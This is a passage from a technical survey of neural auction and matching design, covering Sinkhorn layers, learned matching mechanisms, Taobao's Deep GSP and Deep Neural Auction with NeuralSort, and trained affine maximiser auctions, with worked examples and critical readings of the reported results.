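Curry and colleagues compute the gradient by unrolled differentiation, which means backpropagating through every update of f and g. This is easy because each update is the logarithm of a sum of exponentials, whose derivatives are softmax weights. *The derivatives of Sinkhorn-Knopp converge* (2022) proves that this gradient approaches the true gradient of the smoothed programme, and that the error eventually shrinks by at least a constant factor with each iteration.

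Forde (2026), in *Support Topology and Gradient Mixing in Sinkhorn Layers*, works out what determines that factor. Backpropagating through one cycle multiplies the gradient for the column adjustments by a matrix whose rows each sum to one. In the two-by-two case, each cycle shrinks the gradient by the factor (2p − 1)², which is 0.01 for ε = 0.5 and 0.58 for ε = 0.05. For ε = 0.005 the factor is within 10⁻⁸ of one, so stopping after a few dozen cycles can leave the gradient far from its limit.

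This can happen even when ε is fixed, because P depends only on C/ε. A network that makes all its costs ten times larger sharpens the matching as much as a tenfold cut in ε would. Forde studied attention layers that use the same iteration and proved that large learned scores can push the factor arbitrarily close to one unless the row and column totals force the columns to overlap.

Unrolling also takes memory, because the program has to keep the intermediate matrix from every iteration. For an n-by-n matrix, *JPmHC Dynamical Isometry via Orthogonal Hyper-Connections* (2026) gives storage proportional to n² times the number of iterations. Implicit differentiation uses only the final matrix, so its storage is proportional to n², but its gradient may be inaccurate if the program solves the resulting equations only roughly.

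### What the learned auctions earned

Curry and colleagues trained on 524,288 sampled value combinations in batches of 4,096 for 100 passes, or 12,800 weight updates. Each run of the Sinkhorn algorithm lowered ε in ten steps from 1 to 0.05 and stopped once every bidder's total was within 1 percent of its target. Every cycle ends by rescaling the columns, so the item totals are exact and the seller never promises an item twice. A bidder who should get exactly one item, however, may get anywhere from 0.99 to 1.01. Running more cycles would shrink this error but require more computation.

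The first tests of the network used two settings with one bidder, two items and a known optimal auction, with values drawn uniformly from [0, 1]. If the bidder wants at most one item, the optimal auction offers either item at √3/3 (about 0.577). At least one value exceeds this price with probability 2/3, so the auction earns 0.385 on average. The learned auction earned 0.397, with a measured regret below 0.001.

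If the bidder has to receive exactly one item, the best auction offers one item free and the other for 1/3. She pays only if she values the second item at least 1/3 more than the first, which happens with probability 2/9, so the auction earns only 0.074. The seller cannot withhold both items, so it can charge only for the choice between them. The learned auction earned 0.079 with a measured regret of 0.001.

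Curry and colleagues list the two optimal revenues as 0.393 and 0.069, and attribute the slightly higher revenue of the learned auctions to those auctions' small regret. Chance could also explain the differences, since the standard errors with 1,000 test cases are about 0.008 and 0.004. The learned allocations follow the boundaries of the optimal ones, but with softer edges.

For two bidders the optimal auctions are unknown. Values again come uniformly from [0, 1], and the revenue figures are totals over both bidders:

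| Demand and number of items | Sinkhorn revenue | Sinkhorn regret | Sinkhorn training time | RegretNet revenue | RegretNet training time | VCG revenue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At most one, 3 items | 0.876 | 0.001 | 6 h 20 min | 0.878 | 20 min | 0.048 |
| At most one, 15 items | 0.886 | 0.001 | 3 h 10 min | 0.999 | 26 min | 0.002 |
| Exactly one, 3 items | 0.194 | 0.004 | 2 h 38 min | cannot enforce | – | 0.049 |
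| Exactly one, 15 items | 0.571 | 0.003 | 1 h 29 min | cannot enforce | – | 0.002 |

Where both networks apply, RegretNet did as well or better and trained 7 to 19 times faster. At 15 items, the Sinkhorn network fell 11 percent short of RegretNet, a gap far too large to be sampling noise. The case for the Sinkhorn layer therefore depends on the "exactly one" auctions, where the only comparison is with VCG.

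VCG is a very weak benchmark here, because its payments depend on competition, and with 15 items the two bidders want the same one just 1 time in 15. The winner then pays the smaller of the two bidders' gaps between their first and second choices, which averages 1/31. This gives an expected revenue of about 0.002, as in the table. Simple truthful rules earn far more:

- **At most one item.** Price every item the same and let the bidders choose in turn. With 3 items at 0.60 each this earns about 0.87, and with 15 items at 0.80 each about 1.54.
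- **Exactly one item.** Let the bidders go in turn, and offer each a random remaining item free or her own choice of the remaining items for a fee. With well-chosen fees this earns about 0.20 with 3 items and about 0.62 with 15.

Neither rule gives a bidder a reason to lie, because her report does not affect the prices she faces. The learned auctions roughly match these rules with three items. With 15 items they fall short, and in the "at most one" case both networks earn less than two thirds of what fixed prices would. So the experiments show that the Sinkhorn layer can enforce a constraint that RegretNet cannot, but they do not show that the trained auctions are close to optimal when there are many items.

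The choice of ε affected training as the two-by-two example suggests. When ε was very small, the network learned never to allocate anything, probably because the gradients vanished. When ε was too large, the allocation was too blurred to follow the sharp boundaries of good auctions, which lowered revenue.

Curry and colleagues trained with a moderate ε and then lowered it from 0.05 to 0.02 at test time. The boundaries became sharper and the allocations nearly deterministic. Lowering ε this way can raise regret, however, because the payment network learned its prices for the blurred allocation. If a bidder's chance of winning rises from 60 to 90 percent, for example, and her payment fraction stays the same, she pays 50 percent more. She still never pays more than her reported value for what she gets, but lying may now get her a better deal.

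### Matching two sides without payments

In many markets both sides have preferences and there are no payments, as when hospitals choose doctors and doctors choose hospitals. A matching is stable if no doctor and hospital both prefer each other to their current partners. No mechanism can be both stable and truthful for everyone, so a designer has to give up some of one to get more of the other.

The standard stable mechanism is deferred acceptance. Each worker proposes to her favourite firm, each firm provisionally keeps the best proposal and rejects the rest, and rejected workers propose to their next choice until nobody is rejected. Workers cannot gain by lying, but firms can. Ravindranath, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Learning for Two-Sided Matching*, give this example, with each list running from most to least preferred:

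| Worker | Preferences | Firm | Preferences |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| w1 | f2, f3, f1 | f1 | w1, w2, w3 |
| w2 | f2, f1, f3 | f2 | w2, w3, w1 |
| w3 | f1, f3, f2 | f3 | w3, w1, w2 |

If everyone is honest, f1 ends up with w3, its last choice. If f1 instead declares w3 unacceptable, w3 proposes to f3, which drops w1 for her. Then w1, f1's first choice, proposes to f1 and is accepted.

Random serial dictatorship puts all participants in a random order and lets each one that is still free pick its favourite remaining partner. Nobody can gain by lying, but the outcome is not stable. In the example, w2 and f2 are each other's first choice but are matched only three quarters of the time. A participant may also get a partner when it would prefer to stay unmatched.

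Ravindranath and colleagues trained a network to find compromises between these two mechanisms. Its input is everyone's rankings, written as evenly spaced numbers. The output layer sets a pair's scores to zero if either side finds the other unacceptable, then takes the smaller of two scaled scores for each pair, as RegretNet does for unit-demand bidders. By the extension of Birkhoff's theorem, the result can be written as a lottery over matchings. The matchings are therefore feasible and individually rational for any weights, and only stability and truthfulness depend on training.

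The training loss is

λ × (stability violation) + (1 − λ) × regret

The stability violation of a worker-firm pair is how much the worker would gain by leaving her current mix of partners for the firm, multiplied by how much the firm would gain by taking her. It is zero unless both would gain. Ravindranath and colleagues define regret from rankings, since they need a definition that works without prices or exact utilities. Regret is the most that a participant can increase their chance of getting one of their top k choices, for any k, by misreporting their preferences. A mechanism with zero regret is truthful for every utility function consistent with the rankings.

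Their markets have four workers and four firms, so each participant has at most 120 possible reports. The program checks them all, so the regret it computes for a given set of preferences is exact, unlike RegretNet's.

With λ = 0 the network learned a nearly truthful mechanism that was about as unstable as random serial dictatorship, and with a high λ it came close to deferred acceptance. Intermediate values gave better trade-offs between truthfulness and stability than choosing at random between the two standard mechanisms. When preferences were independent or only weakly correlated, the network was much harder to manipulate than deferred acceptance and almost as stable. When participants largely agreed on who the best partners were, it was much more stable than random serial dictatorship and only slightly less truthful. The comparison is somewhat biased against random serial dictatorship,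 though, because its stability score also includes a penalty for unacceptable matches, which the network rules out by design.

When λ was above about 0.8, participants were also about as well off under the learned mechanisms as under deferred acceptance, assuming honest reports. At low λ, they were worse off than under random serial dictatorship. Ravindranath and colleagues take this as a sign that it is hard to combine truthfulness with a guarantee against unacceptable partners. Their method is limited to small markets because it has to check every possible lie.

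Later designs build in truthfulness. *Learning Neural Strategy-Proof Matching Mechanism from Examples* (Maruo, Takeuchi and Kashima, 2024) trains a differentiable version of serial dictatorship to imitate example matchings. The mechanism stays truthful whatever the network learns and works for any number of participants.

*MenuNet* (Sun and Yokoo, 2026) assigns students to schools. For each student, the network takes the other students' preferences and the schools' priorities and capacities as input, and outputs a probability of admission for each school. The student's own ranking then sets the order in which she tries the schools. Suppose that school A, worth 1 to her, admits her with probability 0.5, and school B, worth 0.6, with probability 0.8. Trying A first gives her 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.74 on average, and trying B first gives only 0.58. Since she cannot change the probabilities,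 an honest ranking is always best.

MenuNet is exactly truthful for students but relies on a penalty in the loss to keep schools from overfilling, the reverse of Ravindranath and colleagues' approach. In Sun and Yokoo's simulations, which had up to 2,000 students and 10 schools, total expected over-enrolment stayed close to the permitted 5 percent of students and exceeded it slightly in a few cases. MenuNet produced less justified envy (a student losing a place to someone with lower priority) than random serial dictatorship and wasted fewer places than deferred acceptance, but students were slightly worse off on average than under either of those mechanisms. Training for 1,000 students took about ten minutes on a laptop-class processor.

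## Deep Neural Auction at Taobao: a second-price auction trained through a soft sort

RegretNet and the Sinkhorn auctions replace the whole auction with a network, and their designers tested them on simulated bidders. Taobao had less room to experiment because its advertising platform handles tens of thousands of page requests a second, with about 400 candidate ads for each, and has roughly ten milliseconds to set the prices. Its engineers kept the second-price format and trained a network to produce only the score that ranks the ads.

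The platform wants clicks and purchases as well as revenue, and sales matter more than usual during shopping festivals. The designers therefore maximise a weighted sum of measures such as revenue, clicks, orders and sales value per ad displayed, and change the weights as business needs change.

### Deep GSP: learning the score by trial and error

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Optimizing Multiple Performance Metrics with Deep GSP Auctions for E-commerce Advertising*, describe the first version, Deep GSP. Its score is

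score = b × π(b, x)

where b is the bid and x is everything else the platform has on the ad and the user, such as the predicted click rate, the product's price and the user's age. A neural network computes π. In the ordinary auction, π would simply be the predicted click rate.

Truthfulness for value maximisers requires a score that rises with the bid and a price equal to the lowest bid that keeps the slot. Deep GSP meets both conditions only approximately. To encourage a rising score, the training loss penalises every sampled ad whose score would fall if its bid rose slightly. Zhang and colleagues chose a penalty over a network with built-in monotonicity because they expected such a network to need more computation and scale poorly. After training, they varied the bids and found a rank correlation between bid and score of 0.96 to 0.99, where 1 would mean that the score always rises. In the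 examples they plotted, the dips were far from advertisers' actual bids.

Finding the exact price would require searching for the bid at which an ad's score equals the next ad's score, running the network again at every step. Zhang and colleagues avoid the search by treating π as a constant, so the price is the next ad's score divided by π(b, x). This price is exact if π does not depend on the bid.

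In the paper's own example, three ads bid 10, 2.4 and 1.3 per click and have click rates of 10, 20 and 30 percent. Ordinary GSP shows the first two and earns 0.87 per page. Ranking by the score (b/10)^0.4 × (click rate)^0.7 puts the third ad in the second slot instead, which raises expected clicks per page from 0.3 to 0.4 and revenue to 1.33. Part of the increase in revenue comes from the approximate price, however. The first ad pays 9.54 per click, although a bid of 8.89 would have kept its slot. Its price depends on its own bid, so it could cut the price to 8.96 by bidding 9. With exact prices the revenue would be 1.24, still well above the 0.87 under GSP.

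On Taobao's logs, the learned π barely changed with the bid. The average ratio of the approximate price to the exact price was between 0.988 and 1.009 for each of six objectives, though overcharges and undercharges could cancel out in these averages.

Deep GSP gets no gradient from the auction because its training treats the ranking as a black box. Instead, a second network, the critic, learns to predict an auction's outcome from one ad's features and score. Training then adjusts the score network to raise the critic's prediction. The platform added random noise to the scores on some live traffic to collect varied data. This method is a form of reinforcement learning (learning from the results of trial actions).

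Zhang and colleagues also added a penalty to protect advertisers from sudden changes in the auction's objective. It applies when an advertiser's utility would fall below 1 − ε times its level under the old auction. In a simulated switch from revenue to clicks, advertisers kept 64 percent of their utility without the penalty and 82 percent with it at ε = 0.2. At that setting, the platform reached 84 percent of what it could achieve without the penalty.

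Zhang and colleagues tested Deep GSP against GSP on 1 percent of Taobao's traffic on 1 August 2020. Deep GSP raised revenue by 1.8 percent, clicks by 6.2 percent and sales value by 3.7 percent when trained on all its measures together. When trained on revenue and sales value only, it raised sales value by 38.7 percent and left revenue almost unchanged.

### Describing the competition without the bids

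Liu and colleagues point out that the training logs are full of contradictory examples, because the same ad with the same features can win one auction and lose another when its rivals differ. A score that depends on one ad alone cannot account for this, so Deep Neural Auction starts with a set encoder, a network that summarises the other candidate ads.

The set encoder uses the same small network to turn each ad's features into 32 numbers. For each ad, it averages these numbers over all the other ads and passes the average through one more layer to get a summary of 16 numbers. The score network takes this summary as input, along with the ad's own features. Because of the averaging, the order of the ads in the input doesn't matter.

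The set encoder reads every feature except the bids. If it also read A's bid, a higher bid from A could raise B's score and push A down a slot. A's price would also depend on A's own bid, because the price comes from B's score. Leaving the bids out prevents both effects.

### A score that always rises with the bid

The score network applies minimum and maximum operations to straight lines. It has 5 groups of 20 lines each, and line z in group q has the value

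exp(w_qz) × b + c_qz

where c_qz collects everything that does not depend on the bid, namely an intercept and a weighted sum of the other features. The exponential makes the slope positive whatever value training gives to w_qz. The score takes the highest line in each group, and then the lowest of these group values:

score = min over q of (max over z of (exp(w_qz) × b + c_qz))

Every line rises with the bid, so the highest line in each group also rises, and so does the lowest of these maxima. The score can therefore be a nonlinear function of the features, but it can never fall when the bid goes up. Liu and colleagues cite a proof that such networks can approximate any function that meets this condition.

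This form also gives the exact price without a search. Let s be the next ad's score. The winner keeps its slot if its own score is at least s, which means that every group must reach s. A group reaches s as soon as one of its lines does, and line z in group q does so at the bid

t_qz = (s − c_qz) / exp(w_qz)

Group q therefore needs a bid of at least the smallest t_qz in the group. All the groups have to reach s, so the bid must satisfy the most demanding one:

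price = max over q of (min over z of t_qz)

The published formula reverses the two indices, taking the maximum over lines and the minimum over groups. The order matters, as an example with two groups of two lines and a next score of s = 4 shows.

| Group | Line 1 | Line 1 reaches 4 at | Line 2 | Line 2 reaches 4 at | Bid the group needs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | b | 4 | 2b − 3 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
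| 2 | 0.5b + 1 | 6 | 2b − 6 | 5 | 5 |

The correct price is 5. At that bid the groups have the values 7 and 4, so the score is exactly 4. The printed order gives max(min(4, 6), min(3.5, 5)) = 4, but a bid of 4 scores only 3 and would lose the slot. In other cases the printed order would charge too much, possibly more than the bid. The error is probably in the paper and not in the software. If the software undercharged, advertisers could win a better slot by overbidding and still pay less than their limit, but Liu and colleagues tested for such gains and found none.

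In a min-max network, each ad's score depends on only one of the lines, here one of 100, so only that line's weights receive a gradient from that ad. *Advances in the training, pruning and enforcement of shape constraints* (2020) reports that such networks converge slowly for this reason, and that replacing the minimum and maximum with smooth versions reduces the error.

The smooth version has no closed formula for the price. Dehghan, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Strategyproof Deep Reinforcement Learning for Online Resource Allocation*, use a smooth min-max network to accept or reject tasks that compete for shared resources. Their program searches numerically for the lowest accepted value, and its error bounds guarantee that the result is never below the true threshold and at most a tiny margin above it. They object to monotonicity penalties like the one in Deep GSP because a penalty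 discourages violations only at the sampled reports. At Taobao, a search would mean rerunning the network many times within ten milliseconds, whereas the hard version's formula gives an exact price with almost no extra computation.

### NeuralSort

The scores now have to become slots, which is the step with a zero slope. Liu and colleagues use NeuralSort, a soft sort that Grover, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Stochastic Optimization of Sorting Networks via Continuous Relaxations*, had designed for other tasks. It starts from an exact formula for the item in each position. For n scores s₁, …, sₙ and position k, define

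g_k(x) = (n + 1 − 2k) × x − (|x − s₁| + … + |x − sₙ|)

If m scores lie above x, a small increase in x brings it closer to those m and takes it further from the other n − m. The sum of distances therefore changes at the rate n − 2m, and the slope of g_k is

(n + 1 − 2k) − (n − 2m) = 2(m − k) + 1

This is positive while at least k scores lie above x and negative once fewer than k do, so g_k increases until x reaches the k-th largest score and then decreases. The ad for slot k is therefore the one whose score gives the largest g_k. For the middle position, the first term vanishes and the formula picks the score with the smallest total distance to the others, which is the median. Grover and colleagues derive the same formula from an identity for the sum of the k largest numbers.

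The formula still contains a "take the largest" step. NeuralSort replaces this with a softmax, so the share of slot k that goes to ad i is

P_ki = exp(g_k(s_i)/τ) / (exp(g_k(s₁)/τ) + … + exp(g_k(sₙ)/τ))

In an example with τ = 1, three ads A, B and C have scores 3, 1 and 0. The distances from each ad's score to the other scores sum to 5 for A, 3 for B and 4 for C.

| | g for A, B, C | Share of A | Share of B | Share of C |
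| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Slot 1 | 1, −1, −4 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| Slot 2 | −5, −3, −4 | 0.09 | 0.67 | 0.24 |
| Slot 3 | −11, −5, −4 | 0.00 | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| Total | | 0.97 | 1.05 | 0.98 |

Each row adds up to one before rounding, so the matrix is row-stochastic and every slot is exactly full. The columns do not add up to one. B occupies 1.05 slots in this soft auction, so a platform that trains on it counts slightly more clicks from B than one ad could bring. A Sinkhorn layer would prevent this because it fixes both row and column totals.

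NeuralSort instead guarantees that the largest entry of each row is in a different column, whatever the temperature, so taking these entries always gives a complete ranking. A doubly stochastic matrix might not give one. For example, if its rows are (0.5, 0.2, 0.3), (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) and (0.1, 0.5, 0.4), the first ad has the largest share of both the first and the second slot. For this reason, *PiRank* (2020) recommends NeuralSort for choosing the top few items.

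The soft shares respond to small changes in the scores, so raising B's score from 1 to 1.1 increases its share of the top slot by about 0.011, whereas a hard sort would leave that share at zero until B's score passed 3. At τ = 0.25 the column totals are within 0.001 of one, but the same increase in score raises B's share by only about 0.0002. As with the Sinkhorn layer, the network can also sharpen the sort by scaling up its scores, even with τ fixed.

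Grover and colleagues tested NeuralSort by training a network to sort images of handwritten four-digit numbers, given only the correct order. With five images, the network got the whole order right 84 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for a network with a Sinkhorn layer. They suggest that the Sinkhorn network did badly partly because it was designed for matchings, which need not follow from any overall ranking. They also found that gradients were less noisy at higher temperatures.

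### The training loss and the return to a hard sort

Let F_i be the weighted sum of clicks, orders and other measures that ad i would bring. With K slots on the page, the main loss is

−Σ P_ki × F_i, summed over all ads i and the slots k = 1, …, K

For revenue, Liu and colleagues use the price from the network's own inverse formula instead of the logged price, because the logged price was set under the old ranking. The gradient flows from this total back through the soft sort and the score network to the set encoder.

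The loss as written has no slot weights, so once τ is small, swapping two ads that are both on the page changes the loss only through their prices. This gives the network little guidance about the order within the page. An auxiliary loss helps. For each logged auction, it sorts all the ads by their F values to get the ideal order, then averages −log P over the entries that match this order. In the example above, the auxiliary loss is 0.28 if the ideal order is A, B, C, and 1.62 if it is B, A, C. Liu and colleagues report that the auxiliary loss made training more stable.

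The logs contain few purchases, because a typical user buys something only after seeing dozens of ads. So Liu and colleagues replaced the recorded clicks and orders with the platform's predicted rates, which they corrected against real behaviour. This gives every ad a value, including ads that the old auction never displayed. But the network then learns to optimise for predicted clicks and orders rather than real ones. If the prediction model overrates a type of ad that GSP seldom showed, the logs contain few real clicks to correct it.

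The temperature falls during training, and Liu and colleagues found that the exact schedule made little difference. They set τ to zero in the live auction, which restores an ordinary sort that gives each ad at most one slot, so the excess in the column totals affects only training. They do not measure how much the objective changes between the soft auction and the hard one. The live system took 6 milliseconds per auction on average and handled nearly a million auctions a second at the peak of the Double Eleven shopping festival.

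### What the tests at Taobao found

For the offline tests, Liu and colleagues trained on 5 million logged GSP auctions from 4 July 2020 and tested on 870,000 from the next day, with three ads per page. They compared four auctions on pairs of goals, such as revenue and clicks, and varied the weights to find the best combinations each auction could reach. Both learned auctions, Deep Neural Auction and Deep GSP, beat GSP and utility-based GSP, a common industry version that adds predicted clicks or orders to the score. Deep Neural Auction also clearly beat Deep GSP.

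They then ran Deep Neural Auction on 1 percent of Taobao's traffic from 25 January to 8 February 2021, about a billion auctions. To make the comparison fair, they adjusted the weights of both learned auctions until revenue matched that of the utility-based GSP, and recorded the gain in one other measure at a time:

| Measure, per ad displayed | Deep GSP | Deep Neural Auction |
| --- | --- | --- |
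| Clicks | +6.43% | +11.58% |
| Orders | +6.38% | +31.26% |
| Sales value | +2.77% | +16.17% |

In a longer test of nearly two months, Deep Neural Auction raised revenue by 5.68 percent, clicks by 18.93 percent, orders by 14.68 percent and sales value by 14.53 percent compared with GSP.

The live tests are strong evidence that the system as a whole improved on what Taobao had, because they counted what real users did. The size of the gain is less certain because Liu and colleagues give no margins of error, which matter most for orders and sales value, since purchases are rare. The gain also depends heavily on the baseline. Deep GSP raised sales value by 38.7 percent over GSP in its own one-day test, but by only 2.77 percent over utility-based GSP in this test. The utility-based GSP used a single fixed weight of 0.8, so a better-tuned version might have narrowed the gap.

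The tests also don't show how much of the gain comes from the soft sort, because Deep Neural Auction differs from Deep GSP in its summary of the competition, its score network, its pricing formula and its training method. When Liu and colleagues removed the set encoder, performance dropped on all four objectives they tried. They also credit the soft sort with part of the improvement, but they did not train the same network by policy search to check.

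Advertisers also have little reason to adjust their bids to the new auction during a test on 1 percent of traffic, because almost all of their results still come from the old one. If the platform switched completely, they could change their bids, and the gains might grow or shrink.

### How close the auction is to truthful

In theory, Deep Neural Auction has both properties that make GSP truthful for value maximisers. The proof assumes that a bid affects the scores only through the bid input. Liu and colleagues concede that this may not hold in practice, because some of the other features are computed from data that depend on the bids. Through an ad's recent cost per click, for example, its bids would also affect its own score and, via the set encoder, its rivals' scores. The auction is therefore only approximately truthful, and Liu and colleagues leave an exactly truthful version to future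 work.

They measured the size of the problem on 1,000 page requests. They took the logged bids as the advertisers' true limits, which is reasonable for value maximisers since the logs come from GSP. For each bidder, they tried 100 random bids between zero and twice the real one and recorded two things:

- **Extra value.** This is the largest percentage gain in clicks from a better slot whose price is still under the bidder's limit. It was zero for all four objectives.
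- **Underpayment.** This is the largest percentage saving that a bidder could make while keeping the same slot. It averaged 0.028 to 0.118 percent, depending on the objective.

For comparison, the saving was 13 to 22 percent in an auction that ranks ads like the utility-based GSP but charges winners their own bids.

If a winner's bid had no influence on its price, the saving would be exactly zero, so the small savings measured probably arise because the bid still affects the price through other features. These figures are lower bounds, as in RegretNet's tests. The test changes only one bid in one auction. If a feature depends on an advertiser's bids over the past week, changing today's bid barely moves it, and the test would miss what the advertiser could gain by bidding low all week.

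The result also applies only to value maximisers. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Contextual Generative Auction with Permutation-level Externalities for Online Advertising*, estimated that a utility maximiser in Deep Neural Auction could increase its utility by misreporting, by 8.4 percent over honest bidding with uniformly distributed values and 10.1 percent with exponential ones. The corresponding gains under GSP were 14.7 and 18.3 percent.

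Deep GSP had also used a measure for utility maximisers. Suppose a bidder bids her value, and both rise by 1 percent. In a truthful auction her profit rises by 1 percent of the value she wins, and in a first-price auction it stays at zero, because she pays everything she bids. The measure divides the actual rise in profit by the rise in a truthful auction, so it is 1 for a truthful auction and 0 for a first-price auction. Deep GSP scored between 0.982 and 0.994, but only in single-slot auctions, where a second-price auction is truthful for utility maximisers anyway.

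Many Taobao advertisers use automated bidding services, which calculate a new limit for each page request from the state of the campaign. The truthfulness result covers the limit reported in one auction, but not how the program, or the advertiser who sets its targets, might choose limits over a whole campaign to get cheaper results. The proof also assumes that a higher slot is worth more. Zhu and colleagues found in Taobao's data that an ad's click rate does not always fall as it moves down the page, because it also depends on the surrounding ads. As a result, a higher bid can win a higher slot but get fewer clicks.

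### Later comparisons

Two later papers include Deep Neural Auction as a baseline, and both find a gain over second-price auctions. Zhu and colleagues, who include Alibaba staff, used Taobao logs from January 2024 but generated new bids from assumed distributions. In *NGA*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2025) at the Chinese delivery company Meituan used about 225 million page requests from a location-based services platform. Their figures come from a model that predicts user behaviour, not from live traffic.

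| Test | Baseline | Revenue | Clicks per display | Orders per display |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Liu and colleagues, live, two months | GSP | +5.7% | +18.9% | +14.7% |
| Zhu and colleagues, offline, uniform values | GSP | +4.8% | +4.1% | not given |
| Zhu and colleagues, offline, exponential values | GSP | +6.6% | +5.8% | not given |
| Zheng and colleagues, offline | Utility-based GSP | +5.0% | +5.3% | +6.1% |

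The later offline tests show revenue gains of around 5 to 7 percent, close to those in the original tests, but much smaller gains in clicks and orders. The numbers are not strictly comparable because the objectives differ, and a platform can trade revenue for clicks by changing the weights. The later papers also promote rival auctions, and may have tuned Deep Neural Auction less carefully than its designers did. Still, the offline tests don't support gains as large as the 31 percent rise in orders.

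Zheng and colleagues also measured how much a utility maximiser could gain by misreporting. They found 8.5 percent for Deep Neural Auction and 11.4 percent for the utility-based GSP, which is close to what Zhu and colleagues found at Taobao.

By August 2023 Deep Neural Auction was fully deployed at Taobao, and Zhu and colleagues tested a new auction against it for a week on 2 percent of the traffic. The new auction earned 3.2 percent more revenue, with 1.4 percent more clicks and 6.4 percent more sales value. Advertisers' return on spending rose by 3.5 percent, which suggests that the extra revenue did not simply come from higher prices. Liao, Li and colleagues (2022) had already reported in *NMA* that their auction at Meituan brought more clicks and revenue than Deep Neural Auction. Their auction also uses a differentiable sort, but applies it to whole lists of ads.

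These successors address the same weakness. The set encoder summarises which ads are competing, but Deep Neural Auction has to score each ad before the ads around it and their order are decided. An ad's score therefore cannot reflect the neighbours that will affect its clicks.

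## Affine maximisers: a soft choice from a menu that stays truthful

An affine maximiser scores complete outcomes instead of individual ads or bidders, picks the highest-scoring one from a fixed menu, and charges for it with a version of the VCG payment. It is exactly truthful for utility maximisers. Choosing the maximum has zero gradient, as a hard sort does, so training replaces it with a softmax over the menu. The live auction uses the exact maximum, so the mechanism stays truthful, though the relaxation in training can reduce the seller's revenue.

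### The choice rule and the payments

The menu is a list of allocations. Each allocation A assigns something (possibly nothing) to every bidder and carries a bonus, a number that training sets and that may be negative. Each bidder i has a positive weight w_i. If b_i(A) is the value that bidder i reports for her part of A, the auction chooses the allocation A* with the highest score:

score(A) = Σ w_i × b_i(A) + bonus(A)

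To find bidder k's payment, the auctioneer computes the scores again without her bid:

payment of k = (highest score without k − score of A* without k) / w_k

VCG is the special case in which the menu holds every deterministic allocation, all weights are 1 and all bonuses are 0.

Suppose two bidders, each with weight 1, bid 0.9 and 0.3 for one item, and the option where the seller keeps the item has a bonus of 0.5. The last column shows a softmax of the scores at τ = 0.1.

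| Outcome | Score | Score without bidder 1 | Softmax share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bidder 1 gets the item | 0.9 | 0 | 0.98 |
| Bidder 2 gets the item | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.00 |
| The seller keeps it | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.02 |

Bidder 1 wins and pays 0.5 − 0 = 0.5. Under VCG she would pay 0.3, so the bonus acts as a reserve price. Weights can make the reserve differ between bidders. With a weight of 0.8, bidder 1 would score 0.72 and still win, but she would pay 0.5/0.8 = 0.625.

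### Why nobody gains by lying

Subtracting the payment from bidder k's true value for A* gives her utility:

(score of A* with k's true values − highest score without k) / w_k

The second term does not depend on her bid, so she wants the allocation with the highest score under her true values. The auction picks that allocation if she bids honestly, so no lie can do better. An honest bidder also never makes a loss, because leaving out her non-negative value cannot raise the best score.

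The argument works for any menu, weights and bonuses, provided they do not depend on the bids, so a badly trained network still gives a truthful auction with poor revenue.

Once the other bids are fixed, the payment formula sets a price for every allocation in the menu, and bidder k receives the one she likes best at those prices. Her report affects which allocation she gets but not the prices. Any auction that works this way for every bidder is truthful.

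### Softmax in training, the exact maximum in use

In training, softmax-weighted averages over the menu replace the chosen allocation and the best allocation without each bidder. In the example, the soft auction collects 0.466 instead of 0.5, a small error that comes with a useful gradient. If the bonus for keeping the item starts at 1.0, the item stays unsold in the exact auction. The exact auction earns nothing at a bonus of 1.0 or 0.95, so its gradient is zero. The soft auction earns 0.27 at 1.0 and 0.36 at 0.95, so training lowers the bonus until the item sells.

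The soft auction would not be truthful. Bidder 1 gets the item with probability 0.98 if she bids 0.9, and a much higher bid would push this to almost 1 for little extra payment, raising her utility by about 0.009. The auction that bidders face uses the exact maximum, which removes this opportunity. It therefore differs from the auction that training improved, but a low temperature keeps the difference small.

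### Learning the menu as well

Earlier work on affine maximisers put every deterministic allocation on the menu. With n bidders and m items there are (n + 1)^m allocations, or 1,048,576 for three bidders and ten items. *Differentiable Economics for Randomized Affine Maximizer Auctions* (Curry, Sandholm and Dickerson) instead fixes the size of the menu and trains its entries along with the bonuses. Each entry is a lottery, kept feasible by a softmax over the bidders and a dummy bidder, as in RegretNet. With a single bidder, the auction reduces to RochetNet, and each entry's bonus is the negative of its price.

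The menus had 2,048 or 4,096 entries and were trained at τ = 0.01. With two additive bidders, two items and uniform values, the auction earned 0.868, compared with 0.878 for RegretNet and 0.833 for a separate Myerson auction for each item. A simpler affine maximiser, whose best parameters Pingzhong Tang and Sandholm had computed directly in 2012, earned 0.871, so training did not find the best affine maximiser. At most ten of the 4,096 entries ever won in 100,000 test auctions, and all the winning entries were deterministic.

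Lotteries matter more for other value distributions. Curry and colleagues used a distribution built to make lotteries profitable, with two unit-demand bidders and four items. Their menus earned 2.06 on average over eight training runs, compared with 0.842 for affine maximisers restricted to deterministic allocations.

The unused entries still help training. A new auction trained with only the few winning entries, reset to their initial values, earned 0.870 in the two-by-two setting, while one trained with the same number of fresh random entries earned 0.772. A large menu therefore seems to help mainly by supplying many starting points. In larger auctions it did not supply enough. With five bidders and ten items, several attempts failed to beat separate Myerson auctions.

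*A Scalable Neural Network for DSIC Affine Maximizer Auction Design* (Duan, Sun and colleagues, 2023) introduces AMenuNet, which uses a transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, to generate the menu. AMenuNet takes public information about the bidders and items as input and outputs the allocations, weights and bonuses. When there is no such information, each bidder and item gets a learned vector instead. The truthfulness argument still applies because the bids are never an input to the network. The paper uses τ = 0.002 for the soft choice and menus of 16 to 1,024 entries.

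The table shows their results for additive bidders with values drawn uniformly from [0, 1]. Every auction except RegretNet is exactly truthful.

| Bidders × items | VCG | Separate Myerson auctions | Lottery menu of Curry and colleagues | AMenuNet | AMenuNet's menu size | RegretNet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 × 5 | 1.665 | 2.076 | 2.235 | 2.277 | 128 | 2.339 |
| 3 × 10 | 5.000 | 5.314 | 5.345 | 5.590 | 512 | 5.541 |
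| 5 × 5 | 3.332 | 3.357 | 2.853 | 3.392 | 1,024 | 3.426 |

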